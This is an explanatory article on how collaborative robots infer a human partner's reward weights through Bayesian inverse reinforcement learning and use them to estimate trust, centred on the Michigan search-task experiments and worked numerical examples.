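# Learning a human partner's reward function during collaboration: trust estimates, behaviour models and team results

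## What is the robot trying to learn, and what does it use the answer for?

A robot that works alongside a person can infer from the person's choices how they weigh competing goals, such as safety and speed. Engineers represent these preferences as a reward function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. They must also decide how the robot uses this function. The robot may use it only to predict what the person will do and how much they will trust the robot, while still pursuing its own goals, or it may replace its own goals with the person's. Researchers in value alignment, the effort to make machines pursue the goals people hold, have mostly assumed that adopting the person's goals is good for the team. A group at the University of Michigan designed an experiment to test that assumption.

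### The search task

Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, had participants play a soldier who searches 40 sites in a simulated town for gunmen, one at a time. Before each search, a drone scans the building and reports the chance that a threat is inside. The screen shows this figure, the average search time with and without an armoured robot, and a recommendation on whether to use the robot. The participant then decides whether to use it. Deploying the robot takes about 15 seconds and protects the soldier completely. Going in without it saves that time, but the soldier loses 5 points of health if a gunman is there. After every site, the participant moves a slider to report how much they trust the recommendations. Participants had 25 minutes for the whole mission, and 23 of the 40 sites held a threat, according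 to *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024).

"Robot" could refer to any of three machines here, but only the program that makes the recommendations learns. The drone only scans, and the armoured robot only shields. The recommendation program also has some prior information about the danger at every site, which the participant never sees, so its advice could in principle be useful.

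Participants hear that they should finish quickly and keep the soldier healthy. Nobody tells them how many seconds a point of health is worth, and that exchange rate is what the robot sets out to learn. Bhat and colleagues give the human and the robot reward functions of the same form, a weighted sum of two losses:

R = −w_h × (health loss) − w_c × (time loss)

The reward weights w_h and w_c determine how much each loss counts. The person's two weights add up to 1, so the robot only has to learn the health weight.

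A person and a robot can agree on the chance of a threat but favour opposite actions because they weight health differently. In a simulation of the task, Bhat and colleagues set the penalty at 10 both for meeting a threat unprotected and for deploying the armoured robot. If the chance of a threat is 60%, a person with a health weight of 0.8 expects to lose 4.8 by walking straight in (0.8 × 10 × 0.6) and only 2 by waiting for protection (0.2 × 10). For a robot with a health weight of 0.4, the corresponding losses are 2.4 and 6, so it favours walking straight in.

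The robot has to give advice 40 times, and bad advice at one site can make the person less willing to accept good advice at the next. To plan over the whole sequence, the Michigan group use a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of step-by-step decisions under uncertainty. It specifies the possible states, the available actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the reward at each step. The current state must contain everything about the past that matters for the future. In the search task, the state is the person's trust in the robot, a number between 0 and 1, and the actions are the two possible recommendations. The transition probabilities describe how trust rises after good advice and falls after bad. The group add a model of how the person responds to a recommendation, since the reward depends on what the person finally does. The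 robot then works backwards from the last site to find the recommendation with the best combination of immediate and expected future reward. This is called trust-aware planning, because the robot chooses its actions by predicting how they will change trust and how trust will change what the person does.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour, whereas solving a Markov decision process starts with a reward function and produces behaviour. Each time the person accepts or rejects a recommendation, the robot shifts its estimate towards the health weights that make that choice likely. Someone who calls for the armoured robot when the chance of a threat is only 30% reveals a lot about their health weight, because under the simulation's costs that choice is the better one only if the weight is above about 0.77.

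### Trust and compliance

The research literature distinguishes trusting an adviser from following its advice. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation involves uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is a behaviour that trust guides without fully determining. It also depends on workload and self-confidence, and an operator who trusts a machine may have no time to switch it on or may decide that doing so isn't worth the trouble. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) makes the same distinction between trust and compliance.

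In the search task, participants can read the drone's report for themselves, so someone who thinks the recommender is useless will still agree with it whenever it suggests what they had already decided to do. The Michigan group's bounded-rationality-disuse model of the human allows for this. In the model, the person follows the advice with probability equal to their trust and otherwise chooses by their own noisy judgement, which may lead to the same action. For example, a person with trust of 0.3 who would pick the armoured robot nine times in ten unprompted is predicted to accept a recommendation to use it 93% of the time. Frequent agreement is therefore weak evidence of trust, and it helps that the experimenters also ask participants directly how much they trust the recommender.

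Lee and See's definition also explains why a robot has to learn about a person's values to estimate their trust. The goals in the definition are the person's, and a robot that is wrong about those goals cannot tell whether its advice served them.

### Three uses and three designs

The robot can use the learned weights to judge its past advice. In the Michigan model, a recommendation succeeds if it gave the person at least as much reward as the alternative would have given. In the earlier example, the robot has a health weight of 0.4 and the person has one of 0.8. Suppose the robot advises going in unprotected and a gunman is waiting. By the person's weights, the advice lost 8 units of reward where protection would have lost 2, so it failed. By the robot's weights, it lost 4 where protection would have lost 6, so the robot records a success. If it used its own weights, this robot would never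 count advice to go in unprotected as a mistake, and its estimate of the person's trust would rise while their actual trust fell.

The weights also help the robot predict whether a person will accept its advice, because someone who rejects the advice acts on their own priorities. Both uses are forms of prediction, and accurate predictions help the robot whatever its goal. But to choose what to advise, the robot needs a reward function to maximise, and someone has to decide whose reward function that should be.

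In *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023) turned these possibilities into three designs and tested them on 12 students. They then tested the designs on 54 in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment*. The table gives the weights each design uses for each job.

| Design | Judging past advice and updating trust | Predicting acceptance | Choosing what to advise |
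|---|---|---|---|
| Non-learner | Robot's own | Robot's own | Robot's own |
| Non-adaptive learner | Learned from the person | Learned from the person | Robot's own |
| Adaptive learner | Learned from the person | Learned from the person | Learned from the person |

The non-learner assumes that the person shares its reward weights. The non-adaptive learner learns the person's weights and uses them to forecast what the person will do, but keeps its own goals. The adaptive learner also changes its goals. Without the non-adaptive learner, an experimenter could not tell whether a difference between the other two came from better forecasts or from the change of goals.

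The non-learner and the non-adaptive learner maximise the same reward function, but Bhat and colleagues expected some difference in their advice because their beliefs about the person differ. In their model, this difference has to come through future trust. Recommending an action never makes the person less likely to take it, so the robot's best recommendation at any single site is the action its reward function favours. But a non-adaptive learner, unlike the non-learner, can predict that telling a cautious person to skip the armour will reduce its influence at later sites, so it may recommend the armour now to keep that influence.

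### Where the ideas came from

The designs join two lines of research. McGill University (2024), in lecture slides on inverse reinforcement learning, traces the problem to 1964, when Kalman asked, for optimal control, how to infer what a controller is optimising from its behaviour. Ng and Russell gave the first formulation for Markov decision processes in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They had two applications in mind, teaching a machine a skill by example and finding out what reward function a natural system is optimising. They also pointed out that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, a difficulty that has persisted since. For example, a function that scores every outcome zero fits any behaviour. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that despite this ambiguity, their algorithm performs nearly as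 well as the expert, measured by the expert's own reward function, even if it never recovers that function.

Trust-aware planning began in robotics. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) had a robot arm and a person clear a table holding three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. The robot could not observe trust directly, so it inferred trust from whether the person stepped in. It learned to move the bottles first and leave the glass until trust was high enough that the person would not stop it. The robot did not have to learn the person's values, because the experimenters used a single fixed set of rewards, with 3 points for clearing the glass and minus 9 for breaking it. They showed participants these rewards before collecting the data for the model.

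Chen's robot also had a different job from the Michigan recommender. It acted, and the person could intervene or stay put. *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (2024) has a similar arrangement, in which a robot either tries to collect an object or asks for help while a supervisor watches. A supervised robot's choice goes ahead unless somebody stops it, whereas in the Michigan search task nothing happens until the person chooses. The recommender therefore observes a definite choice every time, while a supervisor who does nothing may approve or may not be paying attention. A supervised robot with the wrong weights does damage when nobody intervenes, but a recommender with the wrong weights can do damage only if the person follows its advice, so the harm grows with trust.

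### Whose objective is the team's?

Everyone in this field wants to improve team performance, but judging it means choosing a standard, and the work described so far uses more than one.

The designer may set the standard for a good choice. Guo and colleagues used an earlier version of the search task, with heavy protective gear in place of the armoured robot, and chose the weights themselves, 1 for health and 0.2 for time. With their table of losses, wearing the gear is the better choice once the chance of a threat passes about 47%. By this standard, a person who puts it on at 20% is making an error, and a good robot would talk them out of it.

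Success may instead be measured by the human's standard. Abbeel and Ng used the expert's reward function. *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a framework in which the human and robot share one reward function that only the human knows. Bhat and colleagues say there is "no true reward function" in the search task. Before each mission, they ask participants how much they care about health and time, and they use these weights to score the result. The score is the health weight times the percentage of health left, plus the time weight times the percentage of time left.

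The choice of weights can change which mission scores higher. Suppose one mission ends with 80% of health and 10% of time remaining, and another ends with 50% of health and 40% of time. With weights of 0.8 for health and 0.2 for time, the first mission scores 66 and the second 48. With weights of 0.4 for health and 0.6 for time, the first scores 38 and the second 44.

There may also be a standard that neither the person nor the robot holds. The University of Michigan's announcement of the research, *Building trust between humans and robots when managing conflicting objectives*, gives the example of a rehabilitation robot that sets a patient's exercises. The patient may want less pain and the manufacturer may have programmed a fast recovery, but a doctor could reasonably judge both by how well the patient walks a year later. Bhat and colleagues concede that, in their own task, nobody knows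 whether a person's values are the best ones for the job.

*From Proposal to Execution* (2026) has a worked example in which all three standards disagree. A human and a robot choose among three bridges, each with an immediate payoff and a probable later one. The human discounts the future steeply, multiplying the later payoff by 0.2, while the robot multiplies it by 0.99. The safe first bridge is best by the human's calculation, at 16.6 against 14.7 and 5.2 for the other two. The third is best by the robot's, at about 120 against 107 for the second and 23 for the first. If the human's payoffs are combined with the robot's discount factor, the second bridge is best, at 132 against 85 for the third. A robot that adopted the human's reward function, including the steep discounting, would recommend the first bridge, and the human would approve of the advice.

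The scoring rule can favour some designs before the experiment starts. Scoring by the participant's weights favours the adaptive learner, because it is the only design that optimises for them, while scoring by the designer's weights favours the two designs that keep those weights. The participant's weights also depend on how they are measured. The Michigan group score missions by the priorities people reported on a slider, but the adaptive learner optimises for weights inferred from their choices, and people do not always choose the way they say they would.

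## How does the robot infer the reward function from its partner's choices?

The Michigan robot assigns a probability to every possible weight a person might give to health, and updates those probabilities each time the person accepts or refuses its advice. This method, Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, comes from a 2007 paper of the same name by Ramachandran and Amir. Earlier algorithms returned a single reward function, even though Ng and Russell had pointed out that several could explain the same behaviour. In one of Ramachandran and Amir's examples, a high reward in any of three states would explain what the agent does, so an algorithm that returns only one of the three is choosing arbitrarily. A probability distribution can include all three until later choices distinguish between them.

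### Prior, likelihood, update and estimate

The robot starts with a prior, a distribution over reward functions that describes its beliefs before it sees any choices. It also needs a likelihood, the probability that a person with a given reward function would make the choice it has just seen. Ramachandran and Amir assume that people usually pick the better action but sometimes slip:

P(a | R) = exp(α Q(a, R)) / Σ exp(α Q(a′, R))

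Q(a, R) is the total reward the person can expect from taking action a now and choosing as well as possible afterwards, and the sum runs over all the available actions. This formula, known as the softmax rule, gives the best action the highest probability and an action that is nearly as good almost as much. α sets how reliably the person chooses the better action. The Michigan group write it as κ (kappa) and call it the rationality coefficient.

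Bayes' rule combines the prior and the likelihood. The robot multiplies the old probability of each reward function by the likelihood of the observed choice, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

new P(R) ∝ P(observed choice | R) × old P(R)

The new distribution, called the posterior, becomes the prior for the next choice. To chain updates like this, Ramachandran and Amir must assume that the person is trying to maximise their reward, without experimenting to see what happens, and that their way of choosing stays the same over time.

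To act on the posterior, the robot usually needs a single estimate, and Ramachandran and Amir recommend the mean. The mean has the smallest expected squared error, and when the posterior has several separate peaks, it represents the distribution better than the most probable reward function does. They also prove that the best plan for the mean reward function has the highest expected reward when the true function is uncertain. The proof assumes that the reward function doesn't affect what happens after each action. In the search task, the person's weights also affect how their trust changes and whether they take the advice, so planning with the mean is only an approximation for the Michigan robot.

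Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on randomly generated decision problems with 10 to 1,000 states, using simulated agents that chose well but imperfectly. It recovered the rewards more accurately than Ng and Russell's earlier algorithm. Since the agents were programs with known reward functions, the test is good evidence that the inference works but little evidence of whether people choose this way.

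### Accepting and refusing advice

Ramachandran and Amir's expert acts alone. A participant in the search task has just heard a recommendation and may follow it simply because they trust the robot. Bhat and colleagues therefore build the likelihood in two stages. They first apply the softmax rule to the choice the person would make unaided. If the robot recommends action a and the alternative is b, the chance that the person would have picked a anyway is:

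q(a) = exp(κ E[R(a)]) / (exp(κ E[R(a)]) + exp(κ E[R(b)]))

E[R(a)] is the expected reward at the current site, calculated with the person's own weights. The model assumes the person ignores later sites when choosing. If κ is 0, the person picks either option with equal probability, and as κ grows, they pick the better option more reliably.

The bounded-rationality-disuse model then adds trust, written t, which the robot has to estimate separately:

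P(accept a) = t + (1 − t) q(a)

P(refuse a) = (1 − t)(1 − q(a))

The first formula adds the probabilities of the two ways a person can accept the advice, by trusting it or by independently choosing the same action. A person refuses only if they set the advice aside and choose the other option. The health weight appears only in q(a), so the robot can learn about it only when the person chooses independently, and it cannot tell which acceptances were independent choices.

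### One update in numbers

Suppose the chance of a threat is 70% and the robot advises going in without the armoured robot. As in the published simulation, the penalty is 10 for harm and 10 for lost time, and κ is 1. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the robot considers only two health weights, 0.7 and 0.3, and assigns them equal probability.

| | Health weight 0.7 | Health weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
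| Expected loss from going in unprotected | 4.9 | 2.1 |
| Expected loss from using the armoured robot | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| Chance of going in unprotected if unaided | 13.0% | 99.3% |
| Chance of refusing the advice at trust 0.5 | 43.5% | 0.37% |
| Chance of accepting the advice at trust 0.5 | 56.5% | 99.6% |
| Chance of refusing the advice at trust 0.9 | 8.7% | 0.07% |
| Chance of accepting the advice at trust 0.9 | 91.3% | 99.9% |

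If the person refuses, the evidence favours a weight of 0.7 by about 118 to 1. This raises the probability that the weight is 0.7 from 50% to 99%, and the posterior mean from 0.5 to almost 0.7. The likelihood ratio is the same at any known level of trust, because the factor (1 − t) appears in both likelihoods and cancels.

An acceptance weakly favours a weight of 0.3. At trust of 0.5, the likelihood ratio is about 1.76 to 1, which moves the mean from 0.50 to 0.44. At trust of 0.9, the ratio is 1.09 to 1 and the mean moves only to 0.49, because a person with that much trust would probably have accepted whatever their weights were.

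The robot therefore learns less from accepted advice as trust rises. Refusals remain just as informative, but they become rarer. The cautious person in the example refuses 43.5% of the time at trust of 0.5 and 8.7% at trust of 0.9. A robot that gains trust early may be left with a poor estimate of the person's weights and little chance to improve it. At trust of 0.9, it would take about 53 acceptances to cancel the effect of one refusal, and a mission has only 40 sites.

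The strength of the evidence from a refusal also depends on which action the person refuses. If the robot recommends the armoured robot at the same site and the person goes in without it, the evidence favours a health weight of 0.3 over 0.7 by only 7.6 to 1. Someone with a weight of 0.7 loses 1.9 points of expected reward by going in, a small enough mistake that the model gives it a probability of 13%. Someone with a weight of 0.3 loses 4.9 points by waiting for protection, and the model gives that choice a probability of less than 1%.

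All these ratios depend on κ. At κ of 0.1, the refusal that favoured 0.7 by 118 to 1 would favour it by only 1.4 to 1. If κ is set too high, the robot will draw too strong a conclusion from a single choice. Doubling both penalties has the same effect as doubling κ, so a value of κ can be interpreted only alongside the scale of the rewards.

### Where the prior comes from

An uninformed prior treats every weight as equally likely, while an informed prior uses what the designers already know. To build an informed prior for the first experiment in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment*, Bhat and colleagues ran their algorithm on data from an earlier study, starting from a uniform prior, and averaged the results into one distribution for the general population. This distribution leaned towards saving health. The earlier participants had used the same simulated town and came from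 the same population as the new ones, so conditions for an informed prior were about as favourable as they get. In the second experiment, the researchers used a uniform prior to represent a robot with no such data.

If the penalties for harm and delay are equal, a uniform prior makes the robot's reward function favour risky advice at every site until the robot updates its estimate. The prior has a mean of 0.5, and at that weight going in unprotected has a lower expected loss unless a threat is certain. Cautious people will refuse some of this advice, and their refusals quickly correct the estimate, though trust may fall in the process.

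With an informed prior, the robot avoids most of these early mistakes with typical people but takes longer to recognise an unusual person. Suppose the prior makes a weight of 0.7 nine times as likely as 0.3, but the person's weight is 0.3. The robot recommends the armoured robot at the site in the example, and the person refuses. The odds in favour of 0.7 fall from 9:1 to about 1.2:1. After a second refusal, the odds are 6.5:1 in favour of 0.3.

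Designers can also build knowledge about the task into the prior. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a prior concentrated near zero when most situations carry no reward, and one with peaks at both ends of the reward range when a few goal states carry nearly all the reward. For an adventure game, they link the rewards of similar situations, since whether a door is locked makes no difference once the player has the treasure.

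### Sorting people into types

The robot can also start with a prior over only a handful of reward functions, each describing a kind of person. Nikolaidis, Gu and colleagues (2014) did this in *Efficient Model Learning for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, for a job in which a person places three screws and a robot drills them. During training, each of the 18 participants swapped roles with the robot and gave three demonstrations of how they would like it to drill.

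The researchers described each group of similar demonstrations with a table of how likely each action was to follow another. Their algorithm assigned every demonstration to the table that fitted it best, recalculated the tables and repeated the process until the groups stopped changing. It tried between 2 and 10 groups and scored each result for fit, with a penalty for extra groups. It found two types of people: "safe" people, who wanted the robot to wait until all the screws were in place, and "efficient" people, who wanted it to drill each one straight away. The researchers then used Abbeel and Ng's method to learn a reward function for each type.

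The robot treats a new partner's type as a hidden variable when it plans. It estimates the type from a few demonstrations and chooses actions that allow for the remaining uncertainty. To test the estimates, the researchers left out one participant at a time, learned the types from the other 17 and classified the one left out. The classifications matched an expert's labels 96.5% of the time on average. In simulations, the robot also handled random departures from the order a person had demonstrated, whereas an earlier method that learned a separate model for each person did worse as these departures increased.

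The robot can also infer the worker's type during the work. In a second task, a robot held a large box while a person refinished its two sides, and the learned types of worker differed in which side they worked on first. In one run, the worker set off to the right and then turned left. The robot waited until it was fairly sure of the worker's type, then presented the left side.

A robot has much less to learn if it sorts people into types instead of modelling each person individually. Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues (2017) explain in *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* that learning an individual model takes many tedious training rounds when the task is complex. In their pilot studies, people followed only a few main strategies even when a very large number would have worked. But Bayes' rule can never raise a probability of zero, so a robot with only two types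 in its model will treat everyone as one type, the other, or a mixture of both. The screw task may also make the method look better than it is, because the two types were far apart. In the search task, the weight a person gives to health over time can take any value between the extremes, and nobody has shown that people's weights fall into such clear groups.

### From one weight to many

With one unknown weight, the robot can list 101 values between 0 and 1 and update the probability of each after every choice. With three goals whose weights add up to 1, the same spacing gives 5,151 combinations, and with six goals it gives about 97 million. Ramachandran and Amir use sampling to avoid checking every possibility. Their algorithm takes a random walk through the space of reward functions, spends more time where the posterior probability is high, and averages the functions it visits.

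Bhat and colleagues learned one weight and say their method extends readily to more goals with extra computation. The shortage of evidence seems a harder problem, because a yes-or-no answer carries little information and the robot would have to infer several weights from such answers. If the armoured robot also burned scarce fuel, someone who refused it might be saving time or fuel. The robot could tell which only by watching choices at sites where time and fuel use varied independently.

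Robots that learn from physical corrections run into the same ambiguity, even though a push carries more information than a yes or no. In *Physical Interaction as Communication* by Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), a robot arm carries a cup, and a person who dislikes its path pushes the arm. The robot works out the path the person seems to want by bending its planned path in the direction of the push. It then compares the two paths on each feature, a measurable property such as closeness to the table or the tilt of the cup, and updates its weights:

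new weights = old weights + α × (features of the wanted path − features of the planned path)

In this formula, α is the size of the learning step. The robot then plans the rest of the movement with the new weights. To run in real time, it keeps only its best estimate of the weights instead of the full distribution.

Suppose a person pushes the robot to lower the cup but also tilts it slightly by accident, so that the closeness feature rises by 0.4 and the tilt feature by 0.1. If α is 0.5, the formula adds 0.2 to the weight on closeness and 0.05 to the weight on tilt, although the person didn't want the cup tilted. Losey and colleagues compared this rule with one that updates only the weight on the feature that changed most. In a simulation, a clumsy user had to correct the robot in an average of 5.24 timesteps when it updated every weight, and 3.56 when it updated one at a time.

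The researchers also ran two studies with people. In the first, ten people each taught the robot one weight at a time. They used less force and spent less time correcting a robot that learned from their pushes than one that yielded to each push and then returned to its original path. They rated the learning robot's understanding of what they wanted at 5.1 out of 7, compared with 1.7 for the other robot. In the second study, twelve people used both update rules. When the cup's angle and height were both wrong, updating one weight at a time produced more accurate final weights. When only the height was wrong, this rule protected the correct setting for the angle but learned the height less well. People's effort did not differ significantly between the two rules. In both studies, the researchers chose the objective and showed participants the desired path, so the results show how well people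 can convey a known preference through pushes, but not how well the robot would learn a preference of their own.

Adding features makes the problem worse, but the robot can never learn the right reward function if one that matters is missing. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses typed corrections to identify which features matter and demonstrations to learn how much each one matters. When a user types that the robot must not spill coffee on a laptop, a language model can add distance to the laptop as a feature, widen it to cover all electronic devices and remove features that no longer seem relevant. In seven simulated navigation scenarios, the system scored between 0.91 and 1.00, where 1 is the best possible behaviour. A method that could only add features scored as low as 0.59, and its performance declined over longer sequences of corrections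 as irrelevant features accumulated.

The language model fills the gaps with common sense, which works for widely shared preferences but not for personal or surprising ones. The system also ignores what a remark reveals about the weights, so if a user says "even further away", it doesn't infer how much further. In a 12-person study, participants rated the system above the add-only method for understanding their intent, but again the researchers had chosen the preference they were conveying.

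### Other evidence during the work

The timing of a person's intervention also carries information. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) argues for using it to infer the person's goal. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, turned both the timing and the content of corrections into comparisons. They assume that the person prefers the corrected path to the one it replaced. For the period before the intervention, they tried assuming either that the person's opinion of the robot's behaviour falls steadily or that it rises to a peak and then falls. Their model learns to score behaviour so that the preferred item in each pair usually scores higher, allowing for some noise, much as the softmax rule does.

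Wang and Fitzgerald tested the model on 876 corrections from 120 people. Comparisons based on the corrected path were best for inferring the person's goal, and those based on the earlier period were good for predicting when someone would intervene. Combining the two worked well for both tasks, including with people the model had not seen in training. The study used recorded corrections and did not test whether a robot using the model would work better with a partner.

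A robot that only recommends actions doesn't get pushed, but it could use the timing of a person's response in a similar way. Someone who refuses advice immediately may feel more strongly than someone who hesitates before refusing, but the Michigan likelihood doesn't distinguish between them.

All these physical methods learn from someone moving the robot. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) also lets the person move things in the scene instead.

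A user who steers a robot with a joystick gives it a continuous stream of small choices. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015) used the history of these inputs to estimate which of several goals the user was steering towards. As with the softmax rule, an input counts in favour of the goals for which it is a good move. The robot then picks the action with the lowest expected cost across all the goals, weighted by their probabilities, so it can start helping before it knows which goal is right. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) points out that a confident prediction may be possible only when the user has almost reached the goal, so a robot that waits for one gives little help.

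In Javdani and colleagues' user study, people finished faster and with less input using the researchers' system than using one that predicted a single goal and blended its own commands with the user's. Opinions of the researchers' system were mixed, though, because some of the speed came from giving up control. The inference was easier than learning reward weights because the robot only had to work out which of a few objects the user wanted, not how the user would trade one aim against another.

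The robot could also ask its partner directly. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) infers an individual's reward function from their stated preferences between outcomes, and chooses questions whose answers should be informative. This would suit the search task, where a participant could compare a mission that ends with 80% of health and 10% of time remaining with one that ends with 50% and 40%. Under the group's scoring rule, anyone who prefers the first has a health weight above 0.5. The calculation doesn't involve trust, so the answer is equally informative whether the participant trusts the robot completely or ignores it. Another easy improvement would be to base the robot's prior on the priorities that participants already report before each mission, provided the robot allowed for differences between what people say and what they choose.

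### When preferences change

Ramachandran and Amir's second assumption, that a person's way of choosing stays the same, is a problem in long collaborations. The Michigan model lets trust vary but treats the health weight as fixed, so old choices count as much as recent ones. Suppose the cautious person in the worked example refuses one piece of risky advice and later, as time runs out, their health weight changes to 0.3. At sites like the one in the example, they would have to refuse the armoured robot three times to outweigh that early choice. At trust of 0.9, they would refuse only about one recommendation in ten.

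Corrections are also hard to interpret because several pushes in a row may be parts of one request. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) considers the pushes together, whereas Losey and colleagues' method treats each one as separate evidence.

*I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) addresses changing goals. A robot helps a person cook one of up to 30 recipes and tracks several subsets of the person's past actions, each of which might belong to the current recipe. When no subset fits any known recipe, for example because someone who seemed to be making a salad reaches for chocolate, the robot infers that the goal has changed. It then looks for earlier actions that could still be useful, starting with those that appear in many recipes, and discards the rest. In tests, the robot found the new goal faster than one using a standard Bayesian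 filter, and the team finished sooner.

The method works because recipes are distinct and the robot has a complete list of them. A gradual change in how someone weighs health against time is harder to detect. The simplest remedy would be to give older choices less weight, so that a refusal from twenty sites ago counts for less than one from the last site. But that would make the estimate less stable when the person has not changed, and a mission of 40 choices provides little evidence to begin with.

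## How does the inferred reward function become an estimate of trust?

The acceptance model requires a value for trust at every site, which the learned health weight does not provide. The Michigan robots estimate trust from running counts of advice that worked and advice that failed. The learned weights determine whether each recommendation is counted as a success or a failure.

### The Beta trust model

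The tally comes from Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*. Most earlier studies measured trust once, at the end of an experiment, and Guo and Yang wanted to follow it through a task without constantly questioning the person. They represent trust with a Beta distribution, which spreads probability over the numbers between 0 and 1. Two parameters, α and β, set its shape (this α is unrelated to the ones in earlier formulas). The robot uses the mean as its estimate:

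trust = α / (α + β)

Each success adds a fixed amount, the success gain, to α. Each failure adds a failure gain to β.

Suppose α is 100 and β is 50, so trust is 0.67, and the gains are 10 for success and 20 for failure. A success raises trust to 110/160, or 0.69. A failure lowers it to 100/170, or 0.59, which is almost four times as large a change. Besides the gains, the imbalance also depends on the starting level of trust. If α and β still added up to 150 but trust were below about 0.35, a success would change it more than a failure.

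The sum of α and β determines how firmly the person holds their opinion. Someone with α of 2 and β of 1 also has trust of 0.67, but with the same gains a single success would take them to 0.92 and a single failure to 0.09. At 1,000 and 500, a failure lowers trust only to 0.66. Every experience adds to the sum, so trust settles down over time. If the robot succeeds at a constant rate r, trust approaches

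r × success gain / (r × success gain + (1 − r) × failure gain)

With gains of 10 and 20, trust in a robot ends up at 0.67 if it succeeds 80% of the time and at 0.82 if it succeeds 90% of the time.

Guo and Yang chose this model to fit three earlier findings: trust depends on its previous level, failures usually affect trust more than successes do, and trust stabilises with experience. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) also found that failures have a considerably stronger effect than successes.

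The model describes each person with four numbers, the starting values of α and β and the two gains. The robot starts with the values that fitted earlier users, then adjusts them to match the new user's trust ratings. Guo and Yang tested this on data from 39 people who steered four simulated drones while checking the drones' threat alerts, and who rated their trust after each of 100 trials. They gave the model each person's first ten ratings and every tenth one after that. Its typical error (the root mean squared error) was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two older models had errors of 0.101 and 0.139, though Guo and Yang had removed the information about users' behaviour that those models normally use.

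The model also assumes that the robot's ability stays constant, so early failures count as much as recent ones. This assumption fits poorly with a robot that is supposed to improve as it learns. In the example above, ten failures in a row would lower trust from 0.67 to 0.29, and the robot would need 40 successes to restore it, as many as there are sites in a mission.

### Which advice counts as a success

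In Guo and Yang's task, the drones reported danger or no danger, and each report was either right or wrong. The value of advice to use the armoured robot depends on how the person weighs health against time, so the advice can't be judged right or wrong in the same way.

In *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022) instead counted advice as a success if following it would have brought more immediate reward than doing the opposite. They set the reward weights themselves and proposed learning each person's preferences as a next step. Later designs that learn these preferences use the person's estimated weights and count a tie as a success. The test applies whether or not the person follows the advice. If someone rejects advice to go in unprotected and a gunman turns out to be there, the advice still counts as a failure.

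With the simulation's penalties of 10 for harm and 10 for delay, the exact health weight matters little. If the building turns out to be empty, going in unprotected loses nothing and using the armoured robot wastes time, so going in unprotected was the better choice for anyone who gives time any weight. If there is a threat, a person with health weight w loses 10w by going in unprotected and 10(1 − w) by using the armoured robot, so the robot was the better choice if w is above 0.5.

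| What was inside | Advice | Health weight below 0.5 | Health weight above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | Go in unprotected | Success | Success |
| No threat | Use the armoured robot | Failure | Failure |
| Threat | Go in unprotected | Success | Failure |
| Threat | Use the armoured robot | Failure | Success |

The learned weight therefore affects the verdict only at sites with a threat, and only by being above or below 0.5. If a person's true weight is 0.95, a robot that estimates 0.55 will still judge all its advice correctly. But if the true weight is 0.51 and the robot estimates 0.49, it will get the verdict wrong at every site with a threat, which was 23 of the 40 sites in the experiments.

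Trust estimation thus needs much less accuracy than the robot's other tasks. Someone with a health weight of 0.95 has a lower expected loss with the armoured robot whenever the chance of a threat is above about 5%. A robot that estimated the weight at 0.55 would set that threshold at 82%, so it would give this person bad advice and mispredict their choices. It would still record its own failures correctly. A single refusal can move the estimate to the correct side of 0.5, as in the earlier example, where the mean rose from 0.5 to almost 0.7.

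The dividing line depends on the penalties. If the penalty were 10 for harm and only 5 for delay, the line would fall at one third. It is also likely to be sharper than anyone's feelings. A person with a weight of 0.51 loses 5.1 by meeting a gunman unprotected and 4.9 by waiting for protection. The model records a full failure, though the person probably wouldn't blame the robot for such a small difference.

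A robot that stays on the wrong side of the line for a whole mission can greatly overestimate trust. Bhat and colleagues' simulation included a comparison robot with a fixed health weight of 0.5. Like a robot that starts from a uniform prior, it favours going in unprotected at every site. If a gunman is there, the two actions tie, so a robot that judged its advice by these weights would count 40 successes in 40 sites. A cautious person facing 23 threats would count 17 successes and 23 failures. Starting from α of 100 and β of 50, with gains of 10 per success and 20 per failure, the robot would estimate trust at 0.91, while the person's actual trust under the model would be 0.35.

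Asking the person for trust ratings would only partly solve this problem. When the robot records no failures, the formula can only produce trust that rises or stays constant. Refitting the four numbers could lower the estimate until it is about right, but the robot still could not predict that its next piece of risky advice would reduce the person's trust further.

### Good advice with bad luck

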